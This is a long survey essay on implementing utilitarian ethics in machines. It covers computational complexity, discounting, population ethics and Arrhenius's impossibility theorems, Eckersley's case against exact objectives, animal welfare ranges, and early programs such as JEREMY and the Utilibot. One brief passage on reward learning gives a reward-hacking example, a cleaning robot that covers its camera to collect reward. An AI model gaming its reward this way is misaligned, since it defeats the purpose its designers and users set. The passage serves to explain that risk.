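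Railton (1984), in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, describes a "sophisticated consequentialist" who is committed to living in the way that has the best outcomes, but who calculates only when calculating helps. It doesn't help in some emergencies, where the best outcome depends on acting at once. Calculation can also go on forever, because before deliberating, an agent would have to work out how long to deliberate, and before that, how long to spend working it out. Railton's answer is for the agent to develop habits of giving more time to some kinds of decision than to others.

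R. M. Hare made a similar division in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He thought people should mostly follow simple, well-tested principles, and calculate when the principles conflict or when choosing which ones to adopt. He contrasted ordinary people with an imaginary archangel, who knows everything, thinks instantly and has no biases, and so doesn't need the principles. In *Act utilitarianism* (2017), Askell likewise recommends using simple maxims for everyday tasks and keeping the utilitarian criterion in mind for large decisions.

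In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart objected to treating moral rules as more than aids. He argued that someone who cares about happiness has no reason to keep a rule after learning that breaking it would do more good, and he called keeping it anyway "rule worship". His argument is hard to deny, but people often think they have found an exception when they haven't.

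Like Hare's archangel, a fast machine doesn't get tired and could calculate during an emergency that leaves a person no time to think. But the archangel also knows everything, and a faster processor doesn't supply missing facts. Rules also help other people predict what an agent will do. Suppose a medical assistant reveals a patient's secrets whenever it calculates that this would do more good. Patients can't check its calculations, so they may stop confiding in it even if the calculations are correct. The assistant may therefore do the most good by keeping every secret.

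Rules can also save a machine computing time. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius tested three programs on ten simulated situations. The possible acts had values between −40 and 40, which a program could learn only by trying them. The first program tried every act, then compared all their values again whenever the situation came up. A satisficing program was much faster but produced worse outcomes. The third program searched for the best act once per situation and stored it as a rule, which gave outcomes as good as the first program's in a twentieth of the time.

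The stored rules stayed correct because the values in the simulation never changed. In a changing world, the program would need a way to determine when to recheck its rules, and each check takes computation. The program also learned which acts were worst by performing them, which no hospital would allow. So the distinction between criterion and decision procedure still applies to a fast machine, though the machine may be able to calculate in more cases than a person can.

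### How the work grows

The amount of computation needed to choose an action increases steeply when acts can be combined. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, starts with an easy case, in which the program can query an oracle for the value of anything it might do. Finding the best of n single acts takes n queries. But if a plan can contain several acts, and the value of a combination can't be calculated from the values of its parts, there are 2ⁿ − 1 plans to query.

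Thirty acts give about a billion plans. A program that checks a billion plans a second would finish in about a second. It would need 13 days for 50 acts and more than 36 years for 60. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more acts in the same time. If the order of the acts also matters, checking the plans for just 20 acts would take the original program two centuries.

Real programs have no oracle, so they must predict consequences themselves. Calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary network of causes is NP-hard, so a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard. Planning with incomplete information over an unlimited future is undecidable, so no program can find the best plan in every case, however long it runs.

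Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is true if a perfect machine has to solve every possible problem. But the conclusion rests on worst-case results, and many real problems are easier. If the effects of 60 acts simply add up, the program can judge each act separately and choose the ones with positive value. It is dangerous to assume that effects add up when they don't, because two medicines may each help a patient but be lethal together.

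The results are a reason not to use exhaustive calculation as the decision procedure. They are not a special objection to utilitarianism, because they apply to anyone trying to maximise anything, including people. Each shortcut is then a further choice in the specification, because a shortcut such as limiting plans to five acts could change which plan comes first.

### Risk and long-run effects

Even with unlimited computing power, a program needs a way to handle uncertainty. Suppose one plan rescues 50 people for certain, and another has a 60 per cent chance of rescuing 100 and otherwise rescues nobody. The second plan rescues more people on average, 60 against 50, but the first has the better worst case. Stenseke notes that choosing by expected value and choosing by the worst case take about the same computing time but differ greatly morally. A program that maximises expected utility could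 choose either plan, depending on the utilities it assigns. It will choose the certain rescue if it assigns 100 rescues less than five thirds the utility of 50.

Adding up expected lives can also let tiny probabilities of huge benefits determine the choice. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion people has an expected value of a thousand lives, so it ranks above saving 999 people for certain. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), Nick Bostrom imagines a mugger who has forgotten his weapon and instead promises Pascal an enormous reward in exchange for Pascal's wallet. However implausible Pascal finds the promise, the mugger can try to make up for it by promising more.

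A designer could prevent this by capping the value of an outcome, but near the cap, saving another million people would add almost no value. The program could instead ignore probabilities below one in a million. But if it assessed each person's risk separately, it would ignore a one-in-ten-million risk of death imposed on each of a billion people, which would kill about a hundred of them.

Another problem is that nobody can predict the long-run effects of ordinary acts. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman imagines a bandit who spares a pregnant woman in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC. She turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler. Almost any act may have effects this large, because small changes affect who meets whom and which children are born.

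One reply is that the unpredictable effects cancel out, because sparing a stranger is as likely to prevent a future tyrant as to produce one. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts this for cases where we have no reason to expect the effects to go one way rather than the other. The reply doesn't work when there are good reasons on both sides. Malaria nets save children, but they may also affect the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

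Suppose the nets do 100 units of good now and will later do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 of harm. Their expected value is 100 units if the chance of the good effect is 50 per cent, but −20 if it is 44 per cent. A program will return an answer for any probability the designer enters. Whether the chance is 50 or 44 per cent is a factual question, but no trial could settle it in time to help with the decision.

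### Discounting and the horizon

Discounting later welfare can change which option a program chooses. Suppose it can provide either 50 units of welfare now or 100 units in 50 years. At an annual discount rate r, the later benefit counts as 100/(1 + r)⁵⁰ units. This is about 61 at 1 per cent, so the program chooses the later benefit, and about 23 at 3 per cent, so it chooses the immediate one. The choice changes at about 1.4 per cent.

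Economists have defended rates above and below that line. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government discounted future welfare at 0.1 per cent a year, while William Nordhaus used 1.5 per cent. An algorithm using Stern's rate would choose the future benefit. At Nordhaus's rate it would choose the benefit now, which is worth 50, because the future benefit is discounted to about 47.5.

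Some reasons for discounting are factual. Stern's 0.1 per cent represents the chance that humanity will die out before the benefit arrives. Economists also discount money because people in the future may be richer and gain less from each pound, but a program that already measures welfare should not discount for this a second time. Any further discount conflicts with impartiality, and Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Refusing to discount also creates a problem, because one extra unit of welfare a year over an endless future would outweigh any finite sacrifice today.

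A horizon cuts off the future abruptly. In the example, an undiscounted program gives the future benefit full weight if its horizon is 60 years but none if it is 40. Designers may choose a horizon because they lack data beyond it, as with the five-year horizon in a British formula for allocating donor livers, but the program then gives later welfare no weight.

### Whether a reward-maximising learner is a utilitarian

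In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that such a learner is already a hedonistic act utilitarian. Roff compares reward to pleasure and points out that both the learner and the utilitarian choose acts by their expected value. In both cases, people also dispute how far ahead to count that value.

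The comparison holds for the form of the calculation, but it doesn't settle whose good the program maximises. A chess program receives reward for winning, and its opponent's disappointment has no effect on the total. If designers rewarded a program for causing pain, the same algorithm would learn to cause as much pain as it could. Roff accepts that utilitarianism isn't egoism and that the reward comes from outside the learner. A learner therefore pursues the utilitarian goal only if someone has made its reward match everyone's total welfare, which requires deciding who counts, how to measure their welfare and how to put it on a common scale.

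The label "hedonistic" is also doubtful, because reward is a number in an update rule, and the learner needs no feelings to use it. A trained program also doesn't have to judge acts one by one. Training can separate the criterion from the decision procedure, although Roff thinks the two tend to merge. Designers use reward to judge behaviour during training, and the finished program may respond to each situation without estimating any consequences, rather like someone acting on the habits Railton describes.

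Roff's practical warning that maximisation magnifies mistakes in the reward applies regardless of the label. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded whenever its camera shows no dirt may do best by covering the camera.

### A planner with an imperfect model

In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's model of an AI policymaker, the reward at each step is a measure of welfare. It combines people's utilities in the next state of society, using the average, the product or another power mean. They call the policymaker aligned if it always maximises the expected discounted total of these rewards.

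This definition combines welfare across people before combining it across times, and the order can matter. Suppose that under the first option, two people have welfare of 9 and 1 this year, and 1 and 9 next year. Under the second, each has 4 in both years. Taking the square root of the product each year gives 3 + 3 = 6 for the first option and 4 + 4 = 8 for the second, so the planner chooses the second. But over the two years, each person would have 10 units under the first option and 8 under the second. If the planner used the average of the two people's welfare each year instead, it would choose the first.

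Berdoz and Wattenhofer then ask how well a planner can do if its model of society is imperfect. They call a policy probably approximately aligned if, from any state, its expected welfare is within a tolerance ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if the model's error, for every state and act, is less than

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / 8(ΔW)².

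Here γ is the discount factor, and ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible discounted totals. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the true ones.

The condition is very strict. Suppose the planner acts once a year and is allowed to fall short of the best policy by a tenth of ΔW. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, the model's probability for a 50–50 event can be off by only about 0.002 percentage points. At 1 per cent, the limit is about 0.00025 percentage points. If the planner doesn't discount future welfare, γ is 1 and the theorem doesn't apply. A cruder model might still work well, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

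The planner in the proof simulates several possible results of each act, asks a sample of people how satisfied they would be with each result, and repeats the process from every simulated result, to a fixed depth. It chooses the act with the highest estimated total. A sample is enough to estimate average welfare, but a random sample of 1,000 people from a population of a million would miss the worst-off person 99.9 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore excludes the rule that ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person.

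Near-optimal choices can also differ in ways that matter. Among A, B and C, a tolerance of 2 allows the planner to choose either A or C, although the worst-off person has three times as much in C as in A.

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that such policies could be a primary tool for social decisions, because nobody can build accurate enough models of society. They also propose a weaker safeguard, a filter on acts suggested by another program, such as a language model. The filter blocks any act unless it estimates that society could still reach a minimum level of expected welfare afterwards. In theory this works however accurate the model of society is, but the filter blocks more acts as the model gets worse, until it blocks all of them.

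If that happens, the guarantee is that society is probably not in a destructive state at that moment. It doesn't cover later events, such as a flood that arrives when the machine in charge of the emergency budget can't approve any spending. People would have to decide in advance who takes over, and how low the minimum can be before the filter lets through acts they would never accept.

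## Who counts, and how to rank populations of different sizes, 1984 to 2026

The rules so far compare outcomes for a fixed list of people. For a fixed list, dividing total welfare by the number of people doesn't change the ranking, so replacing the sum with the average made no difference among options A, B and C. But a planner that sets health or climate policy for decades also affects how many people are born, and which people. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, mentions smaller decisions that do the same, such as funding condom distribution and giving priority to young patients who may go on to have children. In such cases total and average welfare are different goals, and anyone who writes a program to add up welfare over "everyone" is making a decision about population, perhaps without noticing.

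Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, started the modern debate about these decisions with *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The debate has centred on three rules. Let *n* be the number of people who ever live in an outcome, and let *a* be their average lifetime welfare. The table compares 10 people at welfare 90 with 100 different people at welfare 10.

| Rule | Formula | 10 people at 90 | 100 people at 10 |
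|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × a | 900 | **1,000** |
| Average | a | **90** | 10 |
| Critical level of 5 | n × (a − 5) | **850** | 500 |

Under a critical-level rule, adding a person improves the outcome only if their welfare is above some positive level. The choice of level matters as much as the choice of rule. With a level of 1, the larger population scores higher, 900 to 890, but with a level of 2, the smaller one does, 880 to 800.

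The total rule has a similar gap. With a fixed list, adding the same constant to everyone's welfare leaves the ranking by sum unchanged, so nobody has to find the zero point. When the number of people varies, the zero point can determine which population ranks higher. Greaves notes that philosophers usually put it where a life becomes worth living. If a designer puts that threshold two points higher on the same scale, everyone's number falls by two, the totals become 880 and 800, and the smaller population ranks higher. Subtracting a critical level of two from everyone's welfare has the same arithmetic effect.

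If the average rule covers everyone who ever lives, whether a couple's child would raise or lower the average depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Some climate economists avoid this by averaging within each period and adding up the averages. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* attributes this practice at least partly to computational convenience and tradition. Even when population sizes are fixed, the method gives less weight to each person in a more populous period. Suppose one period has 10 people and another has 1,000, and a policy can give either everyone in the small period 1 unit of welfare or everyone in the large period 0.9. The sum of averages favours helping the small period, because that raises the sum by 1 rather than 0.9, even though it produces only 10 units of welfare in total rather than 900.

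### The repugnant conclusion

Parfit pointed out that for any population with excellent lives, the total rule ranks some much larger population with lives barely worth living as better. For example, a trillion people at welfare 1 have a total of 1 trillion units, while ten billion people at welfare 90 have 900 billion. Parfit imagined the people in the larger population eating potatoes and listening to Muzak, and called the result the repugnant conclusion.

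One can reach the same conclusion without adding up anyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* gives an argument in small steps. It starts with 10 people at a welfare level of 90, then adds 10 people at 20, whose lives are worth living and who do not affect the others. This addition does not seem to make things worse. A population of 20 people all at 60 seems better than the resulting mix, because it has a higher average (60 against 55), a higher total and no inequality. If the addition made things no worse, the population at 60 also seems better than the original 10 people at 90. Repeating these steps leads to an enormous population with lives barely worth living.

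The argument assumes that any two populations are comparable. If the population with 10 extra people is "not worse" only because nobody can rank it against the original, it doesn't follow that 20 people at 60 are better than 10 people at 90.

### What the other rules imply

The average rule avoids the repugnant conclusion but can favor adding people with negative welfare, whose lives are worse than no life at all. Suppose 10 people have welfare 90, and the choice is between adding 100 people at 50 and adding one person at −10. The 100 good lives lower the average to about 54, while the one bad life lowers it only to about 81, so the rule favors adding the bad life. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the sadistic conclusion. Similarly, if 10 people live at −90, adding 10 more at −80 raises the average and so counts as an improvement.

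Critical levels also lead to the sadistic conclusion. With a level of 5, adding 100 people at 4 counts as a loss of 100, while adding one person at −50 counts as a loss of only 55, so adding the one suffering person ranks as better. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name unfair, because people who hold the view would still regret the suffering life, but he could not see how the view could be true. Lowering the level makes this problem milder but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion. Even at a level of 5, 851 people at 6 outrank 10 people at 90. Greaves calls this a dilemma for anyone who has to set the level.

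Compromises have their own problems. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by 1 + k + k² + …, with one term for each person and k between 0 and 1, so that each extra person adds less to the multiplier than the last. For the populations in the table, this formula ranks the 100 people higher when k = 0.999 (952 to 896) and the 10 people higher when k = 0.9 (586 to 100). Arrhenius shows that the formula still leads to the sadistic conclusion. If the population starts as one person at 100 and k = 0.9, the formula ranks adding one person at −1 (about 94) above adding two people at +1 (about 92).

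Theodore Sider instead ranked people from best off to worst off and gave each person's welfare less weight than the last person's. This avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, but it favours the better off. If each weight is a tenth smaller than the one before, an outcome with Jim at welfare 100 and Bob at 20 scores 118, while one with both at 61 scores about 116, although the equal outcome has more total welfare. Sider offered the rule only to show that such a rule was possible.

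### Keeping the fixed list

Many people would rather not count possible people at all. *Utilitarianism* (2026), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, argues that the classical utilitarians counted the current population and the children who would actually be born, but not hypothetical people whose existence might raise total happiness. It argues that the mistake of counting hypothetical people began with Sidgwick, who had already noticed the total rule's implications in 1874.

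A program can't easily use this list, because which children will actually be born depends on what the program chooses. Suppose policy P leads to 10 children at welfare level 80, and policy Q leads to 10 different children at level 30. Whichever policy the program chooses, only that policy's children are actual, and the policy is better for them than never existing, so either choice turns out to be right. Greaves rejects such theories because whether P is better than Q shouldn't depend on which of them happens.

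If a program counts only people who will exist whatever it does, it uses the same list of people to compare all its options, but that list can change when the available options change. If Xavier will exist in any case and Yasmin's existence depends on what the program does, it counts only Xavier.

| Option | Xavier | Yasmin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | Never exists |

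With all three options available, Yasmin's existence depends on the choice, so she doesn't count and Option 1 ranks first by one point. If Option 3 is unavailable, she is certain to exist, so she counts and Option 2 ranks first by 100 to 21.

A milder idea is that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". John Broome showed that "neutral" can't mean "equally good". If adding a person at wellbeing level 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same person at level 100, then that person's life at 5 would be as good as their life at 100. Neutrality therefore requires leaving some pairs of populations unranked. But if the program leaves all populations of different sizes unranked, it can't rank a billion blissful lives above a billion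 and one lives of agony.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Parfit hoped that someone would find a "Theory X" with none of these faults. Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no complete ranking of populations based only on welfare can meet six modest-looking conditions:

- **Dominance:** if two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than anyone in the other, it is better.
- **Addition:** if adding some people who are worse off than everyone else is bad, adding more people who are worse off still is at least as bad.
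- **Limited priority for suffering:** for some number of people, giving that many excellent lives and one person a slightly bad life is at least as good as giving all of them lives barely worth living.
- **No repugnant conclusion.**
- **No sadistic conclusion:** adding people with bad lives is never better than adding people with good ones.
- **No preference for inequality:** a perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with lower average welfare.

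The proof finds populations that the conditions force into a cycle. Call a life "drab" if it is barely worth living, and suppose there are four levels of drabness. For suitable numbers p, q and m:

1. p + q excellent lives and one slightly bad life are at least as good as p excellent lives and q + 1 drab lives at the highest drab level, by limited priority.
2. Those are at least as good as p excellent lives and m + q drab lives one level down. This step combines the addition condition with the bans on the repugnant conclusion and on preferring inequality.
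3. Those are better than m + p + q drab lives another level down, by dominance.
4. Those are at least as good as p + q excellent lives and m drab lives at the lowest level, because the average in the unequal population is lower when m is large.
5. Those are at least as good as p + q excellent lives and one slightly bad life, by the ban on sadistic rankings.

Step 5 returns to the population in step 1, which would have to be better than itself.

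The total rule satisfies every condition except the ban on the repugnant conclusion, so accepting that conclusion removes the inconsistency. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, made this solution harder to accept with a later theorem. He replaced the ban with a weaker condition, which the total rule also violates because it implies something worse than the repugnant conclusion. Ten people at 90 have 900 units of welfare in total, while a thousand people in agony at −90 and 91,000 people at 1 have 1,000 in total. The total rule therefore prefers the second population, and Arrhenius calls this implication the very repugnant conclusion. Someone who accepts the trillion drab lives can still reject it, for instance by giving suffering more weight than happiness.

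### The 2021 statement

In a joint statement, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers agreed that implying the repugnant conclusion is not enough to make a theory inadequate (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021). They also agreed that the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent, and that other properties of a theory may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total rule.

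The signatories had different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about trillions of people, or suspect that readers picture lives barely worth living as lives of misery. Others think that "a life worth living" has no meaning until one chooses a way to rank populations. They also note that theories that rank imaginary populations differently may still give the same answer in every feasible decision. Total and average welfare don't match that widely, since they gave different rankings in the earlier example of 10 people and 100. They could also give different answers to a health ministry deciding whether to fund fertility treatment.

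Commenters on *Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021), a forum post announcing the statement, objected that a list of distinguished names was an appeal to authority and added no new argument. Dean Spears, the corresponding author, answered that the statement takes a substantive position and that collaborative statements are common in other fields. The number of signatures is weak evidence about whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true, but better evidence that serious people accept theories that imply it. A designer who wants to know whether a choice of population rule is neutral therefore has to run the program with the total rule too.

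### Against a single exact objective

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, applied the theorems to AI design in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2018). He argued that a system making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense. Any exact ranking of populations violates at least one condition that people hold firmly, and a machine that maximises such a ranking will act on that violation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists Eckersley's work among the challenges to the common assumption in alignment research that a reward or utility function is a good model of human preferences.

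Eckersley proposed that the machine's objective should be uncertain. One version is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs of populations unranked. Suppose a designer doubts only the ban on sadistic rankings and deletes step 5 of the cycle above. Steps 1 to 4 still imply that adding one slightly bad life is better than adding m drab but worthwhile ones, so the program treats as certain the sadistic ranking that the designer was unsure about. To avoid this, the objective must leave at least two of the steps uncertain.

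The other version gives probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one of Arrhenius's six conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/6 or more. For example, a program that gives the total rule a probability of 60 per cent and the average rule 40 per cent also gives the repugnant conclusion 60 per cent and the sadistic conclusion 40 per cent.

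Arrhenius's 2000 proof requires every pair of populations to be comparable, so gaps in the ranking block it. But he doubted that this would help a theory on which only welfare matters, because such a theory needs a welfare-based reason why a population of excellent lives can't be compared with a population of drab ones. The obvious reason would be that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's, and that leads back to Arrow's theorem.

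Parfit suggested another reason. Lives can differ in the quality of their best experiences as well as in how much welfare they contain, and there may be no precise exchange rate between the two. In a long sequence of populations, each larger and slightly worse off than the last, each population might then be only "imprecisely" equal to the next, as Einstein and Bach are in genius. If A is imprecisely equal to B, and B to C, A need not be imprecisely equal to C, so the sequence need not end in the repugnant conclusion. In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, Arrhenius grants that this might work if the best things in life disappear along the way, but objects that the people at the end could have just as many of the best things as the people at the start, and much more pain.

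Arrhenius's 2011 theorem is a more direct difficulty because it does not assume a complete ranking. Its conditions require some populations to be at least as good as others, and a program that leaves those pairs unranked violates them. Eckersley can reply that leaving a pair unranked is a way to register doubt about a condition without denying it. That describes the program fairly, but the program still needs a rule for unranked policies. It could refer them to a human official, who would face the same inconsistent conditions.

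Probabilities do give the program a way to act, but not necessarily a cautious one. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, show that maximising expected moral value increasingly favours the total and critical-level rules as more lives are at stake, even if one has little confidence in them. If both populations in the table are multiplied by a million, the total rule ranks the larger one higher by 100 million points, while the average rule still ranks the smaller one higher by 80. Suppose a program is 95 per cent confident in the average rule and 5 per cent confident in the total rule, and counts a point on each as equal. The smaller population then gains 76 expected points from the average rule, and the larger gains 5 million from the total rule. Giving the average rule's points more weight only means that the populations must be larger before the total rule decides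 the outcome. A designer who used probabilities to avoid a single exact objective would then have a machine that acted much like a total utilitarian in its largest decisions.

Eckersley's argument is strongest against a designer who thinks one formula can satisfy everyone's convictions, and weaker against one who accepts the repugnant and very repugnant conclusions, because the total rule that implies them is exact and consistent. Accepting them is a moral choice. The theorems show that a designer must make some such choice, but they don't show that this one is wrong.

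### Animals and other candidates

Arrhenius points out that the large population in the repugnant conclusion could consist of sheep, if a theory counts animals. Utilitarians generally count them, because their criterion is whether a being has welfare. Bentham wrote that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk.

A program that includes animals needs estimates of how large their gains and losses are. Researchers have tried to estimate an animal's welfare range, meaning the distance between the best and worst states it can experience, with the human range set at 1. The research organisation Rethink Priorities published the best-known estimates in 2023. Its researchers reviewed evidence on about 90 traits, such as whether an animal will sacrifice something to avoid pain. They used several models to turn the traits into welfare ranges and adjusted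 the results for the probability that the animal feels anything.

| Animal | Middle estimate | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |

The estimates assume that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. Someone who thinks friendship or achievement also makes a life go well would probably give most animals lower values. The estimates also depend on which traits count as evidence. A simpler method compares numbers of neurons. A chicken has 220 million and a human has 86 billion, a ratio of about 0.0026, which is less than a hundredth of the middle estimate.

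Suppose a program can either move 1,000 hens out of cages or relieve 100 people of back pain, and each hen or person would gain a tenth of their welfare range for a year. The people would gain 10 human units. The hens would gain about 33 by the middle estimate but about 0.26 by neuron count, so who gets help depends on the estimation method. The hens come first if their range is more than a tenth of a human's, and the 5th and 95th percentile estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

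Large numbers of animals can outweigh small welfare ranges. At 0.013 each, 100 million farmed flies have as much at stake as 1.3 million people, which is a reason to be careful with a figure whose lower bound is zero. The zero point, where a life becomes worth living, matters again because farming creates animals. Other things being equal, the total rule counts a larger farm as an improvement if a hen's life is slightly better than nothing, and as a loss if it is slightly worse. A welfare range measures only the distance between the best and worst states, so it doesn't locate the zero point.

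Gips's list of candidates included robots as well as whales. The traits researchers use to judge whether animals feel are harder to interpret in software, because a designer can train a program to describe pain or avoid damage whether or not it feels anything. Under the total rule, a mistake about whether a program has welfare would grow with every copy, because each copy of a program with welfare adds another individual to the sum.

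### Infinite populations

Adding up welfare fails if infinitely many individuals count, as they might in an infinite universe or an endless future. If infinitely many people each have welfare 1, the total is infinite, and raising everyone to 2 leaves it infinite. If infinitely many people are at +1 and infinitely many at −1, the total depends on the order of addition. Alternating between +1 and −1 keeps the running total at 1 or 0, while adding two +1s for each −1 makes it grow without limit.

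Comparing outcomes person by person helps in the simplest cases, since it ranks everyone having welfare 2 above everyone having welfare 1. But it conflicts with impartiality. Suppose infinitely many people have welfare 1 and infinitely many have 0, and one person rises from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle, the new outcome is better. But there are still infinitely many people at each level, so the people in the two outcomes can be matched one-to-one with equal welfare in each pair. A rule that ignores who is who must therefore rank the outcomes equally.

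A discount rate or a time horizon can keep the sum of welfare finite if the future is endless. If the universe is infinite in space, the sum would also need a discount or cutoff based on distance, which would make people count for less because of where they live.

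## The first utilitarian programs and formal specifications, 2004 to 2015

The first utilitarian programs avoided most of these problems by having the user list the people affected. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes one called JEREMY, after Jeremy Bentham. It applies hedonistic act utilitarianism, judging each act by the pleasure and displeasure it is likely to produce.

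The user enters an act and the name of a person it affects, then chooses how pleasant the result would be for that person and how likely that result is. JEREMY turns these choices into numbers.

| Pleasure | Code | Likelihood | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very pleasurable | 2 | Very likely | 0.8 |
| Somewhat pleasurable | 1 | Somewhat likely | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | Not very likely | 0.2 |
| Somewhat displeasurable | −1 | | |
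| Very displeasurable | −2 | | |

The user repeats this for everyone affected by each act. JEREMY multiplies each person's two codes, adds up the products for each act, and displays the act with the highest total, or all the tied acts if several share it. Of Bentham's seven circumstances, this covers intensity, certainty and extent. The program has no entry for duration, so a user comparing a pleasant afternoon with a pleasant month has to allow for the difference when choosing between "somewhat" and "very".

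### Running JEREMY again with other codes

Suppose one act would very likely make one person very pleased, and another would very likely make two people somewhat pleased. The first scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 and the second scores 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, so JEREMY rates them equally right. The table shows what happens if the programmers make one choice differently.

| Version | One person very pleased | Two people somewhat pleased | Result |
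|---|---|---|---|
| Original codes | 1.6 | 1.6 | Tie |
| "Very pleasurable" is 3 | 2.4 | 1.6 | First act |
| "Very pleasurable" is 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Second act |
| Average over the people each act affects | 1.6 | 0.8 | First act |

The words "very" and "somewhat" don't imply that one is worth exactly twice the other, so a ratio of 1.5 or 3 is as defensible as 2. The last row also depends on how the user fills in the form. If the user lists all three people under both acts and enters "neither" for those who gain nothing, both averages are about 0.53 and the acts tie again.

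The ranking also depends on the numbers assigned to each likelihood. An act that is somewhat likely to please someone very much scores 1.0, while one that is very likely to please them somewhat scores 0.8. If "somewhat likely" were 0.45 and "very likely" were 0.95, the second act would score higher, at 0.95 to 0.9. The lowest code, 0.2, also has to cover everything from a one-in-five chance to a one-in-a-million chance. Suppose a village fair would very likely please ten people somewhat, with a minute risk that a stage collapses and badly hurts 25 others. JEREMY scores the pleasure at 8 and the risk at 25 × −2 × 0.2 = −10, so it ranks cancelling the fair above holding it, however small the risk of collapse.

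The scale also has a minimum of −2, so the user can't rate agony as any worse than that. If an act would very likely put one person in agony and mildly please three others, its score is −1.6 + 2.4 = 0.8, which is higher than the score for doing nothing. A utilitarian would object that agony is far more than twice as bad as mild displeasure.

Before JEREMY adds up any numbers, the user has decided which acts to compare, whom they affect, how much each person will enjoy or suffer, and how likely that is. The user also has to apply "very pleasurable" to different people in the same way, which requires comparing their pleasure. The programmers have decided that only pleasure counts and that pleasure and displeasure of the same degree cancel out, and they have set how far apart the degrees are.

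Anderson and colleagues claim that a machine can follow the theory at least as well as a person, and perhaps better, given the same data. An ideal version would do the arithmetic exactly, treat everyone impartially and consider every possible act. The claim is fair for the arithmetic, but JEREMY evaluates only the acts that the user thinks of, and it is impartial only in how it adds up the user's ratings. If a user rates their own child's disappointment as "very displeasurable" and a stranger's as "somewhat displeasurable", the child's counts double, and the program cannot check whether the child really minds more.

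### A robot that takes its own measurements

A machine could collect some of the data itself. In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) designed a household robot that would mop floors, make tea and clean kitchen counters. It would also monitor its user's heart rhythm, blood pressure and temperature through a wearable sensor. The robot would estimate how each act might affect the user's health and choose the plan with the highest expected utility. For example, it would mop the kitchen when the user was least likely to walk in and slip. If it detected a stroke, it would call an ambulance.

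Cloos measured welfare on a scale from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for optimal vital signs. A temperature of 104°F might score −800. Cloos thought the scale wasn't arbitrary because the best values for vital signs, such as a blood pressure of 120/80, are the same across the species.

The robot can learn from biology which blood pressure is healthiest, but not how bad a fever is compared with death. If it maximises expected utility, a score of −800 for a fever of 104°F makes the fever exactly as bad as a 90 per cent chance of death and a 10 per cent chance of perfect health. The robot would then treat the fever with a drug that cured 15 per cent of patients and killed the rest, because the drug's expected score is −700. Few patients would agree to that, and measuring their temperature more accurately wouldn't solve the problem.

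The first Utilibot would monitor only one person. Cloos planned to add pleasure and pain in version 2.0 and a second person in version 3.0. The first version therefore needed no common scale or aggregation function, and the same program could have served an egoist, who counts only their own welfare.

### Replacing the sum with several duties

Anderson and colleagues set four tests for an ethical theory. It should never classify the same act as both right and wrong, it should yield an answer in every dilemma, people should be able to follow it, and its answers should agree with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They thought hedonistic act utilitarianism could pass the first three but failed the fourth, because it can permit violations of individual rights, such as killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Della Foresta's essay for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites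 their work as a demonstration that a machine can compute right acts using hedonistic act utilitarianism.

Anderson and colleagues turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who had proposed seven duties in 1930, including keeping promises, repairing wrongs, doing good and avoiding harm. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning it holds unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no method for deciding which duty is stronger except intuition, so they had a program learn a method from cases on which ethicists agree.

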